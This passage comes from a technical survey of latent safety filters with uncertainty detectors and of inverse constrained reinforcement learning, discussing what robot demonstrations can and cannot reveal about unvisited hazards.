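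In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) add a detector to a latent safety filter and call the result UNISafe. An ensemble of networks predicts the next latent state, and the detector measures how much the predictions disagree, excluding ordinary randomness. If the disagreement u exceeds a threshold ε, the filter treats the state as a failure, and the fallback policy learns to avoid it along with the known failures.

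The detector takes the current state and action together as input because a predicted state can look familiar even when the prediction is wrong. In one example, the world model had no data on a car entering a certain region. When given a drive into that region, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A detector given only the predicted state would have classified it as normal.

Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction, a statistical method for choosing a threshold using data held back from training. For each held-back trajectory, recorded from the same source as the training data, they find the level of u that all but a small share of its steps stay below. They then choose ε so that most of these levels fall under it. With 99 trajectories and an allowed error of 5%, ε is the 95th lowest level. A new trajectory from the same source then has at most a 5% chance of having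 a level above ε.

This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data but not missed hazards, because the held-out data contain no examples labelled as unfamiliar. If the ensemble's members happen to agree about a dangerous new state, the state passes as familiar, regardless of the allowed error.

The first test resembles learning from demonstrations alone, because the training data for a simulated car contained 1,000 safe trajectories and none that entered the forbidden area. The filter accepted 93% of safe states and rejected 95% of unsafe ones. Raising ε by 0.3 cut the rejection rate for unsafe states to 43%. A density detector given only the latent state rejected 56% of unsafe states, compared with 87% for one also given the action.

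In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The world model learned from 3,000 safe and unsafe trajectories, and the tests used 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Detector trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% |
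| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, disagreement including randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% |

Seo and colleagues found that the filter without a detector overestimated the safety of unfamiliar actions, and its own fallback policy then proposed such actions. This is close to exploitation of a learned constraint, although the fallback policy sought a high safety value rather than a task reward. Adding the detector cut failures from 30% to 20%. The version trained only on successes, which is the most relevant to expert demonstrations, failed 28% of the time, so safe examples alone were much less useful here than in the simple car task.

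Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, UNISafe had fewer failures than the filter without a detector. They point out that predictions can still be wrong in familiar states, and that their statistical guarantee covers the detector but not the safety of the whole system.

### Familiar states with wrong predictions

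In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested UNISafe with this kind of error. They trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Because the networks in the ensemble had all learned the same normal speed, their disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside it and stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

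Another filter also gave no warning. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes a filter that adjusts its threshold for switching to the fallback policy while the robot is running. In the paper's own tests, this led to fewer violations than a fixed threshold. But the adjustment depends on how consistent the filter's safety estimates are over time. In the slippery zone, the estimates were consistent for several steps because they all came from the same wrong model.

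The errors can also grow when a model predicts many steps ahead. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) studied a widely used type of latent world model on four simulated robot tasks, with five training runs each. When predictions started from unfamiliar states, they tended to drift back towards familiar ones even when the robot would not have. The ensemble's disagreement then fell while the actual error remained high. If the familiar states had high rewards, the model also predicted too much reward. A policy trained on such predictions could therefore learn to enter unfamiliar states because the model wrongly predicts a quick return to high-reward ones.

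Cao and Bansal address this by comparing each prediction with what the robot then observes. Their filter considers all latent states within a certain distance of the next prediction and uses the least safe one. This distance grows when recent predictions have been wrong. In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose immediately, and the filter steered the car away in time. In a simulated robot-arm task with altered timing or delayed images, their method had the highest success rate. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often stalled because it kept classifying ordinary states as unfamiliar.

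The method's guarantee is loose over short periods. With the settings for the simulated arm, it guarantees with 95% probability that the error exceeds the allowed distance in at most 47% of the first 100 steps. The method also limits prediction errors rather than accidents, and it can respond only after detecting an error. At the ford, the robot might predict every step correctly until it met the lion, so the method would have no error to respond to before then.

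### Policies that search for the detector's errors

A detector is also a learned model, so a policy can exploit its mistakes as it exploits those of a constraint network. If the detector is used to forbid states or subtract reward, training moves the policy away from the hazards the detector flags but not from those it misses. Shortcut C might pass both the detector and the constraint network because it resembles A.

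A threshold based on known hazards has the same weakness. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) gives each proposed action a danger score and calibrates the filter on unsafe actions. With 99 labelled hazards and an allowed error of 5%, the filter refuses every action that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest hazard, so it accepts a new hazard with a probability of at most 5%. Seo and colleagues' threshold lacks this guarantee, but the filter can't be calibrated on expert demonstrations because they contain no hazards.

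The guarantee also requires the new hazard to be exchangeable with the calibration hazards, which in practice means that both come from the same source. Suppose someone calibrates the filter on one policy's hazards and then trains another policy to avoid refusals. If the training succeeds, the only hazards the new policy still proposes are ones the filter accepts, so the acceptance rate for its hazards is close to 100% even though the filter has not changed. Mootz and colleagues avoid this by keeping the policy that proposes actions fixed.

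A stricter threshold would catch more hazards but also refuse more safe actions, and how many more depends on the latent state. Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and actions into cells and count the safe examples that share a cell with a hazard. If 30 of 100 safe examples do, any filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse at least those 30. They compared three ways of using safety labels in a visual navigation task: training a classifier on an existing world model, training the world model itself with the labels, and training a separate network on the images. The separate network mixed safe and unsafe examples least. At the same allowed error, its filter refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

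One way to address the problem of search is to keep training the detector on the policy's behaviour. SafeQIL updates its discriminator on the policy's latest states throughout training. This gives the same protection as a constraint network that is still being trained, and it has the same limits. The protection ends when training does, and the detector also penalises new routes that are safe.

Another approach is to search for the errors in advance. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) trains an adversary to pick the most dangerous next state that is close to the model's prediction and that a density detector accepts as familiar. The fallback policy learns to stay safe against this adversary. On a real robot arm, the failure rate fell from 44% to 13%. In two simulated tests with a car, it fell from 11.4% to 3.8% and from 21.8% to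 2.1%.

Without the detector, the adversary could also exploit the world model by choosing dangerous states that could never occur, and the filter would then refuse safe actions. Seo and Bajcsy calibrate both the detector and the range of movements the adversary considers on data from ordinary operation, so the method prepares the policy only for the variation in that data. A slippery zone absent from that data could still produce movements outside the range.

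## What demonstrations leave undecided about unvisited states

A detector can show that a state is unlike anything in the demonstrations, but not why the experts never went there. The state may be forbidden, it may offer no reward, or the experts may never have had occasion to visit it. The demonstrations can be identical in all three cases, and then no training method can distinguish them from the demonstrations alone.

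### Two rules that fit the same recording

The problem appears even in a grid of nine cells, where a traveller starts in the top left cell, wants to reach the top right one, and receives a reward of −1 for every step.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | start | forbidden | goal |
| Centre | expert's route | expert's route | expert's route |
| Bottom | not visited | not visited | not visited |

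The direct route takes two steps. The expert takes four, by going down, along the centre row and back up. If the expert is optimal, there must be a rule against entering the top middle cell, because the expert gave up two points of reward to avoid it.

The demonstration does not show whether the bottom middle cell is constrained. A route along the bottom row takes six steps, so the expert would not use it even if it were allowed. The expert's route is the best allowed route whether the constraint set contains only the top middle cell or both the top and bottom middle cells. Even a thousand recordings of the same trip by an optimal expert would not distinguish between these two possibilities.

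Now suppose the bottom middle cell holds a prize worth 5. Fetching it on the way to the goal takes six steps, for a total of −1 instead of −4. The best policy fetches the prize under the smaller constraint set but not under the larger one. A recording of the expert in this new task would show which set the expert follows, but a policy trained on the old recordings has to act without it.

In the third case, the state also includes whether the floor is wet, and the floor was dry on every recorded day. There may be a rule against walking along the centre row when it is wet, but the expert never had a chance to follow or break it.

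Kim and colleagues note in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that it is unclear how to choose between two constraints that differ only on states the expert never visits. The reward settles some of these cases, such as the top middle cell. But adding a ban on an unvisited place never contradicts an optimal expert's demonstrations, because the expert already obeys the ban and their route is still the best one allowed. Demonstrations can therefore show that a place is safe if an expert goes there, or forbidden if an expert gives up reward to avoid it, but they can never show that an unvisited place is safe.

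### The feasible cost set

In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Li and Liu (2024) describe the set of cost functions that demonstrations determine, which they call the feasible cost set. A cost function is feasible if the expert's policy is optimal under it, and the set contains the feasible cost functions that penalise as few state-action pairs as possible.

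They sort the pairs by the reward advantage A(s, a), which is the extra reward the expert would earn by taking action a once in state s and then behaving as usual. For a hard constraint, this gives three rules:

- If the expert takes a in s, the cost is zero.
- If the expert does not take a, and A(s, a) > 0, the cost is positive.
- If the expert does not take a, and A(s, a) ≤ 0, the cost is zero.

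In the grid, stepping right from the start would save two steps, so its cost can be any positive number. Stepping down into the bottom row only loses time, so its cost is zero. The set therefore contains infinitely many cost functions. None of them forbids the bottom middle cell, because the requirement to penalise as few pairs as possible has already excluded that possibility.

Demonstrations also don't settle whether a different route with the same reward as the expert's is allowed. The traveller can also walk to the centre of the grid, step up into the forbidden cell and then step right to the goal. This takes four steps, like the expert's route, so the advantage is zero and the move has no cost. A policy could therefore break the rule without gaining anything. In their informal account, Yue and colleagues say that any such route must be a violation. That does not follow, since an expert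 with two equally good safe routes may always use the same one.

In a later paper, Yue and colleagues (2025) study when a learned cost keeps a policy safe in a new task. With a hard constraint, every feasible cost function blocks the actions that would earn more than the expert in both the old task and the new one. This guarantee does not cover the prize, because entering the bottom middle cell was unprofitable in the old task. They did not test such a case either. In their experiments, they raised the goal reward from 1 to between 2 and 15 and the rate of random moves from 5% to 10%, but did not make a new place attractive.

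Both papers analyse the whole feasible set, but the 2025 paper shows only one learned cost map for each test grid. *Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead recovers several constraints in practice and lets the user choose. Its algorithm uses recordings of both expert and non-expert behaviour. To check a candidate constraint, a diffusion model (which builds a trajectory by gradually removing noise) generates a rewarding trajectory that respects it. If this trajectory matches an expert's, the algorithm keeps the candidate and looks for another with different scores.

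On three simulated robots, the constraints found in this way led to visibly different behaviour. One made a walking robot lift its foot higher. This variety could help with errors that all members of an ensemble share, because the algorithm pushes its constraints to differ. However, it compares their scores only on trajectories it has generated, so they could all still be wrong about a shortcut it never generated. The user also needs another source of knowledge to choose well between the constraints, since they all fit the demonstrations.

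### Allowing what nothing speaks against

Most methods avoid the choice by adopting a default. The minimal-constraint principle leaves the bottom middle cell open. The main argument for it is that the alternative, blocking everything the experts did not do, can make a policy useless. Yue and colleagues (2025) point out that such blocking trivially satisfies a hard constraint, but the resulting policy may be far from the best safe one.

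Kim and colleagues offer another defence. They argue that learning the constraint everywhere is too ambitious, because a learner often has a reason to visit only some states. In the original grid task, no sensible policy enters the bottom row, so an error there does no harm. Once the prize is added, a policy has a reason to enter that row, and the error can matter.

Zhao and colleagues raise three objections to the principle of choosing the smallest constraint. First, finding that constraint is intractable in continuous spaces. Second, the usual approximation uses a regulariser, and the result depends heavily on its weight. Third, even the exact smallest constraint may not be the one the experts obeyed. The third objection is the most serious, because better algorithms could remove the first two. Real safety rules often overlap. For example, a factory may forbid both a shortcut past a press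 and a longer route past a furnace. Applying the principle would recover the first rule but omit the second as unnecessary.

### Allowing only what is known to be safe

The opposite default is to avoid any place not shown to be safe. Chou and colleagues identify these places with a grid method. A cell is guaranteed safe if a demonstration passes through it. To test whether a cell is guaranteed unsafe, the method assumes the cell is safe and searches for a labelling of the other cells that fits the evidence. If none exists, the cell must be unsafe. The remaining cells are undecided.

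A five-by-five grid has 2²⁵ possible unsafe sets, or about 34 million. The table shows how each demonstration reduces that number for the grid with the U-shaped obstacle, with and without the evidence from shorter routes.

| Demonstrations | Safe routes only | Safe routes and shorter unsafe routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

Safe routes alone leave every unvisited cell undecided, and eight cells are still unvisited after four demonstrations. The shorter routes prove that six of them are unsafe. The two defaults differ only on the remaining two cells: the permissive default permits as many of them as the evidence allows, and the strict default forbids both.

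In larger spaces, the method can prove much less. Chou and colleagues show that if a robot moves at most a distance Δx per step, every guaranteed unsafe state lies within Δx of the hazard's edge. To prove that a particular state is unsafe, the method needs a route that is better than the demonstrated one and safe everywhere else, but any route that goes deeper than Δx into the hazard passes through other unsafe states. For a pond 10 metres across and 10-centimetre steps, the method can prove at most the outer 10 centimetres unsafe.

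A complete ring of that width would still keep the robot out, but the ring may have gaps. An expert who minimises distance and walks along a long straight edge is already on the shortest path, so the walk gives no evidence of what lies beyond the edge. In the experiments, the guaranteed unsafe set was usually much smaller than the real one.

### Mixtures of safe behaviour

A strict default need not confine a policy to the cells on recorded routes. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, apply it to whole policies. They assume that k experts pursue different, unknown rewards but obey the same constraints. They describe each policy π by f(π), the expected discounted totals of some chosen features, such as speed or closeness to other cars. The method accepts any policy whose totals are a weighted average of the experts':

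f(π) = λ₁ f(π₁) + … + λ_k f(π_k), with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢ = 1

Policies whose expected features are a weighted average of the experts' form a convex set. If each true cost is a weighted sum of the features, a policy in this set has a cost equal to the same weighted average of the experts' costs. All of these policies are therefore safe as long as no expert's cost exceeds the budget.

Suppose one driver spends 2 seconds close behind another car and 6 seconds above 50 km/h, and a second driver spends 6 seconds close behind and 2 seconds above 50 km/h. The method accepts a policy with 4 seconds of each, even if nobody has driven that way. It rejects a policy with 1 second of each, because it does not assume that less of either is safer. The unknown rule might require a minimum speed.

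This guarantee holds even if the experts are suboptimal and their rewards are unknown. It also cannot be extended to a larger set of policies. Lindner and colleagues prove that for any policy outside the set, there are rewards and constraints under which every expert behaves optimally and that policy is unsafe. A method that allows policies outside the set must therefore assume something beyond the demonstrations.

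In practice one has to estimate f(π) from recorded runs. With 10 features, 3 constraints, 200 experts and a discount factor of 0.9, the worst-case bound requires about 47,000 runs per expert to keep any excess cost below 0.1 with 95% probability. The experiments gave good results without this guarantee.

Kim and colleagues object that the learner can only replay what experts have done, and so may do very badly in a new task. This objection is partly right mathematically. If the reward is also a weighted sum of the features, its maximum over the convex set lies at a corner, and every corner is one of the experts, so the best accepted policy earns no more than the best expert would in the new task. Lindner and colleagues compared their method on 10×10 grids with an idealised imitator that simply picked the best demonstrated policy. The imitator matched their method exactly when the environment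 stayed the same, but only their method remained safe when it changed.

The method did better in a driving simulation, where it learned from left and right turns at a crossroads and then had to drive straight on. It did so safely and with a good return, while the imitator did much worse. Presumably the learned constraints limited things like speed and distance but not which exit the car took. The method needed about 200 demonstrations to learn policies with high returns. When the optimiser found no policy inside the safe set, the car stopped before the crossroads and received no reward.

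The choice of features determines how strict the default is. If the features count visits to each state, no weighted average of experts who avoid the ford can include a crossing, so the method rules out crossing it. If they record only speed and distance travelled, the method may accept a policy that crosses the ford. The guarantee then no longer applies, because the true cost depends on something the features leave out. SafeQIL applies a softer version of the same default by lowering the value of undemonstrated behaviour, and its effect similarly depends on what its discriminator classifies as familiar.

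### Demonstrations from several tasks

Demonstrations of several tasks can make the choice of default less important. Kim and colleagues use experts who perform different tasks with known rewards under the same constraint. They train a separate policy for each task and learn a single constraint that has to explain all the differences between these policies and the experts. A state that one expert has no reason to visit may be on another expert's direct route. If it is, that expert either visits it, which shows that it is safe, or takes a detour, which is evidence that it is unsafe.

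One experiment tested this in a maze where a four-legged robot could walk through the walls, with a penalty of 1 for each step inside them. The experts demonstrated ten tasks with different starts and goals. On the published maps, which divide the maze into 100 cells, a network trained on one task found all the real walls but also marked 15 free cells as walls. These false walls would have blocked more than half of the tasks. The network trained on all ten tasks matched the true map in every cell.

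Combining ten networks, each trained on one task, worked less well. Averaging their outputs produced 16 false walls. Taking the highest output in each cell, a common way to make ensembles cautious, produced 33. The experiment is good evidence that more tasks reduce over-constraint, but not that they reveal hidden hazards, because the single-task network had not missed any walls.

Kim and colleagues also work out how many tasks are needed in theory to identify the constraint completely. Their condition requires as many independent optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, each of whom would get more reward without the constraint. A five-by-five grid with four moves per cell would need 100 experts.

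A weaker guarantee covers new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the old ones. It requires accurate estimates of how well each candidate constraint does on average. By the paper's formula, estimating 1,000 candidates to within 0.1 per time step, with 95% probability, requires about 2,100 tasks. The guarantee still applies only to the average. If one task in a thousand leads past the ford, and the policy meets the lion on every such task, the average over all tasks hardly changes.

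### Choosing what to ask the expert

Demonstrations are more useful if the learner can choose them. The exploration strategies of Yue and colleagues (2024) send the learner to the states where its estimate of the cost is least certain. In each state it visits, the learner also observes what the expert would do there. These observations make the exploration informative about the constraint, since a visit alone shows only how the environment responds. However, they require an expert to be available to act in states that the experts did not choose to enter, some of which may be dangerous.

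Of the two strategies, BEAR reduces uncertainty for all policies, while PCSE explores only with policies that might be optimal. On four small grids, PCSE needed the fewest samples of the six strategies tested. On two of the grids, however, the learned constraint never fully matched the true one, because some forbidden cells had no influence on the expert's best behaviour. More exploration under the same reward would not have found them. Because PCSE focuses on high-reward policies, it is probably less suitable for finding hazards that matter only after the reward changes.

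*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) measures how much choosing the demonstrations improves what is learned. Its method fits a Gaussian process to the existing demonstrations and samples several plausible constraints from it. It then finds the most uncertain point on each constraint's boundary and sets a start and a goal on either side of that point for a new demonstration. The shortest safe route between them will probably follow the real boundary there and reveal its shape.

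For a simulated quadcopter avoiding an hourglass-shaped obstacle, the method classified 99.2% of 27,000 test points correctly, compared with 94.2% when it chose starts and goals at random. Random choices led to about seven times as many errors. With a simpler vehicle and three other obstacles, the method's accuracy was 99.6% to 100%, compared with 94.9% to 99.1% for random choices.

An optimiser supplied the demonstrations in the simulations, so these figures do not show how well people would answer such requests. The method may also request a demonstration from a starting state that it estimates is only 30% likely to be safe. A person could refuse, which would be informative, but the method does not use refusals.

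### Which rules demonstrations can teach

The rules that are easiest to learn from demonstrations are those that keep experts from doing something that would help them in ordinary work. A driver in a hurry gains from going faster and following more closely, so a speed limit or a safe distance affects almost every trip. Rules about places that experts have no reason to enter don't change what experts do, so the demonstrations contain no evidence of them.

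Rare hazards are even harder to capture in demonstrations. If a hazard comes up once in 10,000 trips, 200 demonstrations have only a 2% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 demonstrations. Skilled experts can make the problem worse because they avoid situations that lead to danger, so they seldom show how they would respond to it.

One encounter is also weak evidence. In the two-bridge example, the forbidden route is worth 10 and the safe one 9. Under the maximum entropy model, each time the expert takes the safe bridge, the odds that the other is forbidden rise by a factor of about 3.7. One such trip raises a starting probability of 1% to 3.6%, and it takes four to pass 50%. If the choice comes up once in 10,000 trips, four encounters take 40,000 trips on average.

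Direct questions can be far more efficient than more demonstrations. In the example of Chou and colleagues, no demonstration could decide between the last two cells, but two yes-or-no questions would. However, it is hard to know what to ask. A robot that asked about every undecided state would never finish, and an ensemble whose members all make the same error gives no sign that a question is needed.

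Labelled violations, such as the whole-trajectory labels used in *TraCeS*, can reveal hazards that offer no reward. Like a return above the expert's, a whole-trajectory label does not identify the unsafe step, but it can also flag a run that earned very little. In the block-pulling test by Seo and colleagues, the safety filter failed less often when its detector was trained on failures as well as successes. However, someone must first produce the violations, in a simulator or in reality.

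Corrections have a different advantage, because they come from states the learner's own policy reaches. If a supervisor takes the controls as a robot heads for the ford, the robot gains evidence about the shortcut that the demonstrations missed. But the supervisor may have acted because of the danger or only because the route looked odd, so a correction is more useful if the supervisor explains it. A correction also comes too late if the robot has already reached a state where nobody can prevent an accident.

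A written rule doesn't require an encounter with the hazard. Someone who has heard of the second lion can forbid the ford before any robot goes near it, and the ban holds however attractive the ford becomes. Written rules are therefore especially suitable for rare and severe hazards, while demonstrations are better for trade-offs that people find hard to put into words, such as how closely to follow another car in the rain. The author of the rule still has to think of the hazard, and the robot has to be able to detect it. A robot that senses only its own position can't follow a rule against entering water unless someone has marked the water on its map.
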